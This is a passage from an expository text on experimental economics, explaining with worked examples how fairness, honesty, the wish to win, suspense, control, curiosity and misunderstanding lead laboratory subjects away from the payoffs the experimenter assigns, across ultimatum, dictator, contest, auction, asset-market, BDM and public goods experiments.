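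Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple way to describe these choices in 1999. They assumed that people dislike unequal payoffs, especially when they are behind. If a person receives x and the other player receives y, the person's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) is how far the person is behind, or zero if they are not behind, and α measures how much each dollar of that gap hurts. The last term is the equivalent for being ahead, with β measuring the hurt per dollar. β is no larger than α and less than 1. If α and β are both zero, the person cares only about their own money.

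A responder who accepts $2 from a pie of $10 ends up $6 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth zero. Accepting is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to a responder with an α of 0.25, who therefore accepts, and 2 − 3 = −1 to one with an α of 0.5, who refuses. Responders accept this offer if their α is below one third and refuse it if their α is above.

A responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α), so an experimenter can infer preferences from refusals. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused 30 percent of the pie. On this model, those who refused must have had an α above 0.75. Another group in the same experiment accepted low offers more readily, so an experimenter can't measure α once and apply it to everybody.

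### Larger payments and competition

Smith's dominance condition requires the money to outweigh whatever else the subject cares about, and paying more will not achieve this if the responder's utility follows the formula above. When the pie grows from $10 to $10,000, a 20 percent offer grows from $2 to $2,000, and the gap between the two players' shares grows from $6 to $6,000. Both terms in the formula are a thousand times larger, so anyone who refused the $2 should also refuse the $2,000. In Harrison's inequality for dominance, the subjective cost δ would rise in proportion to the payment.

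Early experiments seemed to support this prediction. Researchers compared pies of $10 and $30, $5 and $100, and $10 and $100, and found little difference in offers or refusals. But proposers seldom made low offers, so the researchers could not learn much about how responders treated them. *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (List, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) used much larger pies and a design that produced many low offers. The largest pie was worth about a year's income, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to refuse the same percentage of the pie, and at the highest stakes almost nobody refused.

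The formula is therefore wrong about very large sums, and experimenters can achieve dominance if they pay enough. But few can afford to pay a year's income for one decision. At the usual stakes, paying several times as much may leave the problem about as large as before.

Competition can be a cheaper remedy. Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10 to two responders at once, and a coin flip decides who gets it if both accept. A responder who refuses can no longer be sure of stopping the proposer from keeping $8, because the other may accept. With more than two players, Fehr and Schmidt average the payoff gaps over the other players. If the rival accepts, a responder with an α of 0.5 who refuses is behind both of them and has a utility of −0.5 × (8 + 2)/2 = −2.5. Accepting gives an even chance of that same utility or of winning the $2, which is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6/2 = 0.5 if β is zero. The average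 is −1, which is better than −2.5, so someone who would refuse $2 as the only responder accepts it here.

Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, report that when responders compete with each other, they refuse far fewer uneven offers and proposers offer much less. When proposers compete for one responder, the responder gets almost all the money. This helps explain why induced values predict prices well in double auctions. Traders may care about fairness as much as other people do, but no single trader can do much to change how unequal the result is.

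### Giving money away

A responder who refuses $2 makes the proposer poorer, so this decision could reflect envy, anger or a wish to punish. The dictator game removes these motives by removing the responder's choice. One player, the dictator, divides a sum of money, and the other must accept the division. If assigned payoffs controlled preferences, the dictator would give nothing.

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that 64 percent of dictators gave something and that the average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 28.3 percent of the money. So those who gave must have given about 44 percent on average. Fehr and Charness cite a lower typical figure of around 20 percent.

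Fehr and Schmidt's formula accounts for both giving and refusing, which neither pure altruism nor pure envy can do, but it is also too simple. If a dictator with $10 gives away $1, the gap between the players shrinks by $2, so the gift is worthwhile if 2β is greater than 1. The same comparison applies to each further dollar until the players have equal amounts. The formula therefore predicts that dictators with a β above one half will give exactly half, and those below it will give nothing. But the givers averaged 44 percent, so some must have given less than half.

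The amounts also depend on how the experimenter describes the choice. In the taking game, the other player starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 7,262 decisions from 39 experiments and found that dictators leave the other player with more in this version than they give in the ordinary one. Keeping $7 and leaving $3 produces the same payoffs in both versions, so a preference about final payoffs alone can't explain the difference.

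How players get their roles also affects how much they share. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which subjects bid in auctions to become proposers or responders in an ultimatum game. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's. Proposers then offered about a third of the pie, and hardly any offered half. People apparently feel entitled to some of an advantage they have paid or worked for, but they tend to share money that the experimenter has simply given them.

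### Refusing to lie for money

Subjects may also give up money to stay honest. Suppose an experimenter asks subjects to roll a die in private and pays them $1 for each spot they report. A subject who rolls a two can report a two and get $2, or report a six and get $6. If lying would feel worse than giving up $4, the subject tells the truth. If subjects cared only about the assigned payoffs, they would all report a six, whatever they rolled.

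Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, describe an experiment by Zhong, Bohns and Gino in which subjects could earn more by cheating on a test. In a brightly lit room, fewer than a quarter cheated, so most gave up the extra money. In a slightly darker room, more than half cheated, although the dimmer light did not make cheating harder to observe. Such a strong effect from a small change in lighting needs independent confirmation. Some of the honest subjects may also have feared discovery or not thought of cheating.

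When experimenters pay subjects to state their beliefs, a dislike of lying encourages truthful reports, but a large enough financial incentive to misreport may overcome it. Experimenters can't know in advance how large that incentive must be.

### When payment changes the motive

Paying someone for an action can change their other reasons for doing it, such as fairness or honesty. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments and found that payment often has this effect. It more commonly weakens social motives, which economists call crowding out, but it sometimes strengthens them, which they call crowding in. These findings conflict with what Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call the separability assumption, that payment changes the financial reward for an action and leaves the person's other reasons alone. We make this assumption if we picture the subjects in all of these examples as adding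 up separate values for money and for fairness or honesty, then choosing the option with the larger total.

In one of these experiments, children under two readily helped an adult get an out-of-reach object. After the experimenters rewarded them with a toy for helping, they helped 40 percent less, even though the toy should have been an extra reason to help. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the reward changed what helping meant to the children.

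Suppose a task costs a person $2 worth of effort, but helping is worth $3 to them, so they do it unpaid. An experimenter who adds a 50-cent payment expects the total benefit to rise to $3.50. But if being paid at all makes the task feel like a job, and the value of helping falls to $1, the total is only $1.50 and the person stops. A $2 payment would bring the total back to $3, and the person would start again. An experimenter who tested only the $2 payment would see the person do the task and might wrongly conclude that money was the reason.

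In that example, the existence of a payment weakens the motive, and its size makes no further difference. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this a categorical effect. An effect can also be marginal, so that each additional dollar weakens the motive a little more. If every dollar of payment took away 50 cents' worth of goodwill, payments would be half as effective as their dollar amounts suggest.

The survey identifies several ways payment can change motives. It may reveal something about the person who offers it, such as a lack of trust. When the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year, apparently because the new rule angered the firefighters. Payment can also suggest that the situation is a market, where people normally look after themselves. It may also make people feel controlled. Over time, it may affect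 which preferences people learn.

Crowding in sometimes happens when the incentive comes from other members of the group. In experiments where members contribute to a shared fund, some pay to fine those who contribute nothing, and the fines can strengthen the others' willingness to contribute.

These effects make it harder to check for dominance as Harrison recommended, because a subjective cost δ measured in an unpaid session, or at one level of pay, may not hold at a different level of pay. The problem is probably smallest in markets for tokens, since few people have moral views about tokens that payment could weaken. It is more serious in experiments on sharing, helping and honesty.

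### Hiding payoffs and identities

The lottery-ticket results partly support privacy, Smith's usual remedy. When players in Roth and Malouf's games knew only their own prizes, the average gap from the equal split that Nash's theory predicts was never more than 2.5 points.

*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports similar evidence from bargaining between buyers and sellers. When sellers did not know what the object was worth to the buyer, buyers with high values made low offers, as if their values were low, and the sellers accepted them. Sellers were also more willing to accept an unfair price from a buyer who could not have known that it was unfair, so they cared about the buyer's intentions as well as the final payoffs. These sellers still cared about fairness when the values were hidden, but they lacked the information they needed to act on it.

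People may also compare something other than money. In 1982, Roth and Malouf reported another experiment, in which players divided chips that were worth money. In two of the games, giving player 2 one more chip meant giving player 1 two fewer, so the players could choose 50 chips each or, for example, 90 for player 1 and 30 for player 2. When players knew only the value of their own chips, Nash's theory predicted that player 1 would get 37.5 more chips than player 2. Because the players could not compare money, they divided the chips almost equally, with average differences between 2 and 7.3 chips.

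This finding changes the interpretation of the ticket results. When the prizes were hidden, Nash's theory predicted an equal split of the tickets, but a simple habit of dividing whatever was on the screen into equal parts would lead to the same split. The first experiment therefore could not distinguish between the two explanations. The results of the second experiment supported the habit.

In another game, most pairs accepted unequal shares when equality would have meant wasting tickets. The rules allowed at most 60 tickets for player 1 and 30 for player 2, so equal shares would have required player 1 to throw away 30 tickets without helping player 2. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each.

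Anonymity is a separate precaution, because people may share money to look fair. In 1975, Nydegger and Owen had ten pairs of students bargain face to face over 60 chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so each player earned 40 cents. In Roth and Malouf's experiment, anonymous players at computer terminals, who also knew both values, reached much more varied agreements. On average, these fell between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. Meeting in person probably strengthened the pressure to be fair, though the two experiments also differed in the chip values and other details.

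But anonymity does not remove social motives. Fehr and Charness point out that experimenters ordinarily run ultimatum and dictator games once, between strangers who never learn each other's identity, yet players still made the refusals and gifts described above. The experimenter can still see who made each decision, so dictators may give money to impress the researcher. To rule this out, some experimenters use double-blind procedures, which prevent them from linking a decision to the person who made it.

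Feeling anonymous may affect giving as much as actual anonymity does. Zhong and colleagues had some dictators wear dark glasses and others clear ones. Those in dark glasses gave much less, although everyone sat at a computer in a closed cubicle and the glasses could not have made them harder to identify. This result comes from the same paper as the result about cheating in a darker room and needs the same caution. If it is right, experimenters who hide subjects' identities still do not know how private the subjects think their choices are.

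Privacy also limits what an experimenter can study. Experimenters can use lottery tickets to test Nash's theory while hiding the money prizes, but people outside the laboratory often know roughly what the other side stands to gain. A theory that works only when people don't know this would be of limited use for explaining how they bargain.

### What a refusal measures

Many economists now regard these results as discoveries about people rather than failures of method. Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind. They also point out that the definition of a game includes the players' preferences, whereas the experimenter knows only the payments. Strictly speaking, then, two people dividing $10 under ultimatum rules are not playing the game for which theorists derived the selfish prediction. Güth and Kocher argue that refusals disprove the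 assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but not the assumption that they are rational in a broader sense. Smith himself expected subjects to behave like the people in the wider economy from which experimenters recruit them.

This view is convincing when the aim is to learn what people care about. It is less helpful for testing a theory of bargaining, because the experimenter needs to know the players' preferences before the experiment begins. Fehr and Schmidt's formula could supply those preferences if α and β were stable. An experimenter could estimate the two numbers for each person in one task, add the social terms to the payments, and work out what the theory predicts for another task. But the effects of stakes, of taking instead of giving, and of earned roles all suggest that the numbers would change between tasks.

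The social experiments also depend on induced value, because economists use money as the scale for measuring fairness. A subject's refusal of $2 is evidence of how strongly they object to the other player getting $8 only if they wanted the $2 and understood that refusing meant losing it.

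## Motives to win, to take part and to find out

Subjects also give up money for reasons unrelated to anyone else's earnings. They may enjoy winning or suspense, want something to do, prefer to make their own decisions, or be curious. In these cases the task itself attracts them, whereas Smith's theory allowed for tasks that subjects find tedious.

### Bidding for a prize worth nothing

Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, had groups of four students at Purdue University bid for a prize of 120 francs, or $2. Each student started every round with 120 francs and could bid any part of it. Students paid their bids whether they won or lost, and each student's chance of winning equaled their share of the total bids. A student who bid 30 francs when the other three bid a total of 90 had a 25 percent chance.

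If one student bids e and the others bid S in total, the student's average profit is

120 × e/(e + S) − e

A student's expected profit is largest when 120 × S/(e + S)² = 1, where e is the student's own bid and S is the total of the other three bids. If all four bid the same amount, S is 3e and the predicted bid is 120 × 3/16, or 22.5 francs. The students bid 34.1 francs on average. They lost an average of 4.1 francs each per round, whereas they would have made 7.5 at the predicted bid.

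After 60 rounds, Sheremeta ran one more contest with a prize of zero. The students knew they would pay their bids and learn only whether they had won. Even so, 42 percent bid something, and 12 percent bid more than 30 francs (50 cents). The average bid was 11.8 francs, about 20 cents.

If winning itself is worth w francs to everyone, on top of the prize, the formula gives a bid of 3w/16 when the prize is zero. A bid of 11.8 then implies that w is about 63 francs, or $1.05. Adding this to the 120-franc prize raises the predicted bid in the ordinary contest to 34.3, almost exactly what the students bid.

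A pleasure of this size could easily change the result of an auction. In the earlier first-price example, raising the bid from $6 to $6.50 cost about 5 cents on average but made winning 14 percentage points more likely. A bidder who values winning itself at 40 cents would gain from the higher bid.

The pleasure of winning explains less of the overbidding than the close match suggests. The 58 percent of students who bid nothing for the worthless prize still spent 31.3 francs a round in the contests with a real prize, compared with a prediction of 22.5. The average for all students was about 37, so those who showed no wish to win for its own sake still overbid by roughly 60 percent as much as the average student. In the ordinary contest, a student who wanted only money and expected each rival to bid 34 should have bid just 8 or 9. The figure of 63 francs also assumes that all students valued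 winning equally, although most bid nothing for the worthless prize.

Some students were probably confused, since those who did better on a quiz about the rules tended to bid less. But after allowing for quiz scores, each extra franc a student bid in the contest with no prize was still associated with bidding about a quarter of a franc more in the contests with a prize. Habit is harder to rule out, because the students had already entered bids for 60 rounds and some may have just typed in another number when prompted, much as bidders who moved from money to lottery tickets kept their old bids. The free 120 francs may also have made them careless. In another contest experiment, subjects who had earned their starting money bid 11 to 16 percent less.

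Sheremeta's students also played a two-stage contest, in which the winners of two pairs met in a final. Theory predicts total bids of 90 francs in both contests, but the students spent 136 francs in the one-stage contest and 170 in the two-stage one. A pleasure in winning can explain the difference, because a finalist can enjoy it twice. It explains the first-stage bids less well, since the model predicts 27.1 francs and the actual average was 18.9.

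An experimenter can remove the winner by dividing the prize in proportion to the bids. This doesn't change the predicted bid for a risk-neutral person, but it also removes the risk. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2018), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared several kinds of contest and attributed the departures from theory to a combination of risk aversion and the pleasure of winning.

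### Human and computer rivals

People who enjoy beating other people should care less about beating a computer. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* describes an experiment by Delgado and colleagues in which participants bid in an auction against a person or played a lottery game against a computer. In both, they tried to choose a higher number than the opponent. The striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards, was less active when participants lost to a person than when they lost to the computer. Delgado and colleagues suggested that people bid too much because they fear losing a social competition.

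Bids alone cannot distinguish fear of losing from joy of winning. A bidder who would feel 50 cents better after winning has the same extra reason to bid high as one who would feel 50 cents worse after losing. The brain measurements may help tell them apart, though the two tasks differed in more than the opponent.

*Pyrrhic victories* reports an experiment that changed the social setting and kept the auction the same. Participants bid more when the experimenters set up the auctions as a rivalry between Stanford and Berkeley. With about 40 participants, the difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test but would have narrowly missed significance in the usual two-sided test. Both groups moved closer to the best bid with practice, so at least part of the overbidding was a mistake.

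Reasoning errors are a particularly good alternative explanation in common-value auctions, where the object is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only an estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, and that estimate is usually too high. A bidder who overlooks this will overpay even without wanting to win for its own sake. Koch and Penczynski changed such an auction so that bidders no longer had to work out what winning would imply about the value, and more of them avoided the error.

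In a related comparison by Ngangoué and Schotter, described in UCLA Anderson Review, subjects overbid in common-value auctions but bid close to the optimum when they knew the size of the prize but were uncertain of their chance of getting it. A general love of winning should have raised bids in both cases. Lower bids against a computer may reflect an easier problem rather than a weaker wish to win, because a subject who knows how the program bids has less to work out.

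### Suspense and a falling price

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody buys. Choosing the price at which to buy is, in theory, the same decision as choosing a sealed bid in a first-price auction, so both auctions should produce the same prices. Cox, Roberson and Smith (1982) found that Dutch prices were significantly lower than first-price prices in laboratory auctions. Kagel and Levin (1993) ask whether gaps like this arise because the experimenter has failed to control something in bidders' utility.

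EconPort's *Dutch Auction and First-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* describes a Dutch auction in which the price started at $17.70 and fell by 40 cents every two seconds. Some subjects later said they had enjoyed the "suspense of waiting". If so, they may have let the price fall further than was good for their earnings.

Suppose a bidder could make $2 by buying now. Waiting for the next price drop would add 40 cents to the profit, but the bidder gets nothing if a rival buys first. A bidder who cares only about money should wait if the chance of losing the object is below 0.40/2.40, or 16.7 percent. If another two seconds of suspense are worth 5 cents to the bidder, the limit rises to 0.45/2.40, or 18.8 percent. Tripling the profits lowers it to 1.25/7.20, or 17.4 percent, because the suspense is still worth only 5 cents.

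Larger payoffs should therefore narrow the gap between the two auctions. In *A Test that Discriminates Between Two Models of the Dutch-First Auction Non-Isomorphism*, Cox, Smith and Walker (1991) tripled the payoffs, found no significant effect, and rejected suspense as the explanation for the gap.

They instead favored the explanation that bidders misjudge probabilities. Suppose a rival is equally likely to stop the clock at any of 40 prices. Once 20 have passed without a sale, the chance that the rival will buy at the next one is 1 in 20. A bidder who still thinks it is 1 in 40 underestimates the risk that the rival will buy first, and waits too long. This error does not depend on the payoffs, so tripling them should not change the gap.

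But the test works only if the value of suspense stays fixed when the stakes grow. Waiting may be three times as exciting when three times as much money is at stake, just as an unfair offer from a larger pie leaves a larger difference to resent. In that case the gap would also stay the same. The experiment therefore counts only against its designers' model, in which suspense adds a separate, constant amount to the satisfaction from money.

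In *Time is Money*, Katok and Kwasnica (2002) varied how long bidders had to wait for the price to fall. Each auction had three bidders with values between 1 and 100 tokens, and the price fell by 5 tokens every 1, 10 or 30 seconds. In sealed-bid auctions with the same values, the average price was 64.9 tokens. When the price fell every second, all six groups of subjects paid less, averaging between 56 and 62 tokens. When it fell every 30 seconds, most groups averaged between 64.5 and 67.5, and overall revenue was higher than in the sealed-bid auctions.

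Katok and Kwasnica explain the reversal with two motives. Bidders enjoy the wait at first, but they also value their time, and a slow clock makes the auction longer and duller. A subject could leave the laboratory sooner by paying a few more tokens to stop a slow clock. The explanation would also fit an internet experiment by David Lucking-Reiley, in which Dutch auctions for trading cards lasted for days and raised more money than sealed-bid auctions.

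The slow-clock result is good evidence of impatience. It's harder to tell whether subjects enjoyed the fast clock, because a bidder who reacted a second late would have paid 5 tokens less, which is most of the difference from the sealed-bid price.

### Trading for something to do

Subjects come to a market experiment expecting to trade, and they often have nothing else to do. Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative bubbles in experimental asset markets*, studied this in markets for an asset that pays a random dividend each period and becomes worthless after the last one. In earlier experiments, prices in such markets regularly rose far above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Traders may overpay because they hope to resell at an even higher price.

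To rule this out, Lei and co-workers allowed each subject either to buy or to sell, but not both. Every owner received the same dividends, so subjects had little reason to trade unless their attitudes to risk differed, and no reason to pay more than the dividends could bring. Subjects traded anyway, and bubbles still formed.

Lei and colleagues had only three markets of this kind, with cash and dividends that varied across the experiment. Tucker and Xu (2024), in *Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited*, repeated the work with 250 subjects in 32 markets. Each unit paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 francs per period, with equal chances, for 15 periods. At the start of period 7, with nine dividends left, a unit would pay 216 francs on average and 540 at most. From that period on, the average price in the no-resale markets was higher than the most a unit could still pay. About 44 percent of all trades in those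 markets were at prices that guaranteed the buyer a loss.

Both teams also gave subjects a second market, in a commodity with ordinary induced values and costs, and trading in the asset fell. Tucker and Xu report that trades per unit dropped from 4.18 to 1.78 in the typical market with resale. According to Lei and colleagues' active participation hypothesis, subjects do some of their trading only because the experiment offers nothing else to do.

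Subjects with two markets to watch also had less time for each. Periods in Tucker and Xu's experiment lasted three minutes, so a trader busy with the commodity might have skipped asset trades they wanted to make. An alternative that took no attention away from the asset, such as permission to leave early with the same pay, would be a clearer test.

A wish to take part can explain why people trade, but not why they pay so much, since they could trade just as often at lower prices. In Tucker and Xu's experiment, the second market did not reduce overpricing. When they combined it with the ban on resale, overpricing was worse than in the ordinary market, contrary to what Lei and colleagues had expected from their few sessions. Many buyers may have misunderstood how the asset lost value.

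Tucker and Xu suspect that the ban on resale, which was meant to isolate one motive, gave subjects new reasons to pay too much. Buyers began with cash and no asset, and they could only buy. On average, 44 percent of the units changed hands in the first period. Each sale took a unit off the market for good, so buyers had plenty of cash to spend on fewer and fewer units. In another study, Tucker and Xu let everyone buy and sell but taxed away all gains from resale, and the bubbles largely disappeared.

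### Keeping the decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people would give up to make a decision themselves. A principal could keep the right to run a risky project or hand it to an agent. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan, and explain how it works in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

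Whoever has the right to decide chooses one of two projects and a level of effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. Effort costs that person 0.01 times its square, in points. In one version, a success brings the principal 220 points from her preferred project or 190 from the agent's, and a failure brings her 100. If she keeps control and chooses an effort of 50, she pays 25 points and has an even chance of ending up with 195 or 75, an average of 135. If the agent takes over, she pays nothing for effort and gets 190 or 100, which also averages about 135 if the agent's effort is 39.

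Before learning the agent's choice, the principal states the lowest effort for which she would hand over the right. If she demands 60, she rejects agents who would have earned her up to 154 points on average, giving up as much as 19 points to keep control.

She might also demand 60 because of her attitude to risk or her feelings about the agent's earnings. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's answers into two lotteries, without telling her where the lotteries came from. One had the chances and payoffs that she and the agent would face if she kept control, and the other had those they would face if the agent took over and exerted the minimum effort she had demanded. She then stated the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each lottery. Her earlier answer implied that she was indifferent between the two situations, so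 if she now valued the second lottery more, the difference was the value she had placed on making the decision herself.

Subjects in Switzerland, France and Japan all placed a substantial value on the right to decide. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) reports that Bartling and colleagues found this value rose with the stakes, so an experimenter can't expect larger payments to outweigh it. Neri and Rommeswinkel had subjects bid for the right in their own experiment and estimated its average value at about 20 percent of the difference between the best and worst payoffs.

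The two later studies disagree about the motive. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people dislike letting someone else interfere in their outcomes. Ferreira and colleagues replaced the agent with a computer program in one treatment, and in another had the program decide on behalf of a person who only received the payoffs. Subjects still valued control when no other person could interfere with them or be subject to their power. Ferreira and colleagues therefore attribute this to self-reliance, a wish to carry out one's own decision.

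Bartling and colleagues argue that their design excludes many other explanations, including risk and social preferences, loss aversion and an illusion of control. It would still be hard to detect a principal who mistakenly set a high minimum to make the agent work harder, as a seller asks for more than an object is worth, even though the agent chooses without seeing the minimum. She would demand too much in the first part but answer correctly about the lotteries, where there is nobody to bargain with, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that she valued control. Subjects had less reason to bargain with a program that they knew picked its effort at random, so the result with computers makes this explanation less likely, but it does not rule out that some subjects misunderstood what the minimum was for.

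### Paying for information with no use

Information can raise a person's earnings only if it could change a decision. Suppose $20 is in box A or box B, and the subject wins it by choosing the right box. A coin flip has set the chance that it is in A at either 90 or 60 percent, and the experimenter offers to reveal which one for $1. The subject should choose A in both cases, so the information leaves the overall chance of winning at 75 percent. Buying it lowers the expected payoff from $15 to $14.

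In Eliaz and Schotter's *Paying for Confidence* (2010), subjects paid to learn how likely it was that the choice they were about to make was right, even when the answer would not change their choice. Eliaz and Schotter attribute this to a wish to feel confident when choosing. This motive differs from curiosity, because someone who wants to feel confident while choosing should lose interest in the information once the choice is final, whereas a curious person would still want to know.

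In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett and colleagues (2016) let participants pay for an early indication of the result of a lottery they could not influence. Participants gave up money to get it, and confidence in their own ability cannot explain why. But waiting to hear about one's own winnings can be unpleasant, so they may have been paying for relief. An experimenter could check by varying the prize. Relief should be worth more when more money is at stake and nothing when none is, while curiosity may remain even then.

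In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger at the risk of electric shocks*, Lau and colleagues (2020) studied curiosity about things that did not affect anyone's earnings. Participants watched magic tricks and decided whether to accept a gamble in which they might learn the secret or might face an electric shock. The more curious they were about a trick, the more willing they were to take the risk. Worry about money can't explain this, but not knowing how a trick works may itself be uncomfortable, and curiosity is then hard to distinguish from a desire for relief. Participants may also have thought they could use the secret to entertain friends. Because they risked a shock rather than money, the experiment does not give curiosity a monetary value that we could compare with the other motives.

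Subjects may also buy useless information because they think it is useful. In the box example, someone who misreads 60 percent as 40 percent would plan to switch to box B in that case. If the figure really were 40, the information would raise the chance of winning from 65 to 75 percent and be worth $2, so $1 would look like a bargain. The experimenter can catch this mistake by asking, before the sale, which box the subject would choose after each possible answer. A subject who names A both times and still pays the dollar cannot have paid because they planned to use the information.

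## Telling misunderstanding from preference

A subject who pays a dollar for useless information may be curious or may have misread a percentage. Most departures from assigned payoffs could likewise reflect either a preference or a mistake. To tell them apart, experimenters can use an object whose value they know, remove the motive they suspect, or remove the risk from a lottery.

### A card worth $2

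Students in the token markets had little trouble acting on an assigned value. Cason and Plott (2012) got a very different result with another rule in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*. They gave each student a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2. The student wrote down a selling price, then uncovered a randomly chosen posted price. As when Berg and colleagues' subjects priced bets, a student whose price was no higher than the posted price sold the card at the posted price. The other students got $2 for their cards.

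This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism applied to selling, and the best price to write is $2. A student who writes $2.50 keeps the card when the posted price is $2.30, and ends up with 30 cents less than if she had sold it. A student who writes $1.50 sells the card when the posted price is $1.70, and ends up with 30 cents less than if she had kept it. Only 16.7 percent of the students wrote a price within 5 cents of $2.

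The card had no use apart from the $2, so a price of $3 could not reflect a liking for it. Cason and Plott concluded that some students thought they were playing a different game. These students apparently believed that the lowest offer would win and that the winner would receive the amount of the offer, as in a first-price auction. Some students' answers about what they should be paid were consistent with this belief.

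Suppose the posted price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $6. A student who expects to receive the written price b, if it is no higher than the posted price, would calculate average earnings of

2 + (b − 2) × (6 − b)/6

This is largest when b is $4. If posted prices run up to $8, the best price under the mistaken rule is $5. An experimenter who didn't know the card's value might conclude that the range of possible prices had changed how much the students wanted the card. Economists have cited results of this kind as evidence that preferences depend on how a choice is framed. But the students in this example want only money, and they correctly calculated the best price for the rule they mistakenly thought applied.

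Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, found even fewer correct prices but doubted that students were mistaking the rule for a first-price auction. Students who made that mistake should do well in a real first-price auction, so the researchers tried both. Students who faced the two tasks together treated them as the same, despite being warned that they were different. The researchers concluded that the misconception that explained prices under the original rule could not also explain choices in closely related versions.

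In *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2019) assigned 269 students in Athens to either the original rule or the first-price rule. The card was worth €5 and the posted price was between zero and €8, so the best price was €5 under the original rule and €6.50 under the first-price rule. Just before each task, about half of the students memorised one letter and the others six, which left the second group less attention for the task.

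| Experiment | Within 5 cents of the card's value, first try | Second try |
|---|---|---|
| Cason and Plott | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| Bull and colleagues | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| Drichoutis and Nayga, one letter to memorise | 7.6% | 16.7% |

If the Athens students had mistaken the original rule for a first-price auction, their prices should have clustered around €6.50. Among students with one letter to remember, only 2.3 percent of prices were within 26 cents of that amount, compared with about 6.5 percent if prices were random. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, because a student who made this mistake and had the average risk aversion that Drichoutis and Nayga estimated would still do best with a price of about €6.45.

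When students had to remember six letters, the share of prices near €6.50 rose to 10.7 percent. But the share within 20 cents of €5 fell from 15.2 to 5 percent, the share that random prices would produce. Drichoutis and Nayga also found these prices close to random in their statistical model. They concluded that overloaded students were guessing, while students who did well on a reasoning test were largely unaffected.

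The card therefore gives good evidence that people don't follow a rule, but much weaker evidence of what they think the rule is. It also doesn't establish that every odd result from such a rule is a mistake. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015), in *Game form misconceptions are not necessary…*, randomly assigned subjects to be buyers or sellers. They used a good of known value and questions about payoffs to identify who understood a price-list version of the rule. Even among subjects who understood it, sellers asked for more than buyers would pay. The gap that Kahneman and colleagues found with mugs can therefore arise without a misconception, as their token markets had suggested.

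### Contributing to a shared fund

Where the suspected motive is kindness, an experimenter can remove the people who would benefit from it. In a public goods game, each member of a group of four might receive $10 and put any part of it into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally. A member who contributes c to a fund of C ends up with

10 − c + 0.4 × C

Each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to the giver and 40 cents to each of the other three members. The giver therefore loses 60 cents on each dollar, so anyone who cares only about their own money should contribute nothing. If nobody contributes, everyone has $10, and if they all contribute everything, everyone has $16. But a member who keeps the $10 while the others contribute everything ends up with $22.

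Suppose a subject contributes $5. If she understands the formula, she is giving up $3 so that each of the others gets $2 more. But if she noticed the 1.6 and overlooked the division, she expects $1.60 back for every dollar and may be contributing in the hope of a profit.

An experimenter can't tell misunderstanding from preference by watching how subjects respond to each other. If the others all give the same amount, then under Fehr and Schmidt's formula a subject with a β above 0.6 will match them, because holding back a dollar gains 60 cents but puts the subject a dollar ahead of everyone else. A subject who doesn't know which contribution pays best may also match the others, assuming that they know.

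Experimenters can remove kindness as a motive for contributing by paying subjects by rank, with the largest prize for the member who earns the most in the game. The prizes add up to a fixed amount, so contributing can't make the group richer, and each dollar contributed puts the giver a dollar further behind everyone else. Contributions that continue under rank payment are probably due to confusion. But rank payment also gives subjects who enjoy winning a new reason to contribute less, so the fall in contributions would exaggerate the role of kindness. The experimenter could measure this effect with another group, whose members see their ranks but receive their ordinary earnings.

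The experimenter can also replace the other three members with computer programs whose contributions do not depend on what the subject does. If subjects gave $4 on average when playing with people and $2 when playing with programs, the experimenter could attribute half of the $4 to confusion. This calculation assumes that subjects are equally confused in both games and feel no obligation to a program.

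People may treat computers socially, out of habit or because the situation seems to call for sharing. In that case, part of the $2 would come from a social motive the experimenter had failed to remove. Ferreira and colleagues' subjects, for example, gave up money to make a decision themselves even when a program would otherwise have made it. But a game with programs may also be easier to understand, because subjects don't have to guess what other people will do. They would then be less confused than usual, and the comparison would underestimate the role of confusion.

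The experimenter can check for misunderstanding by asking each subject how much they should contribute to earn the most money. Someone who answers "nothing" and still gives $2 to a fund shared with computer programs has not misunderstood the payoffs.

### Lotteries without the risk

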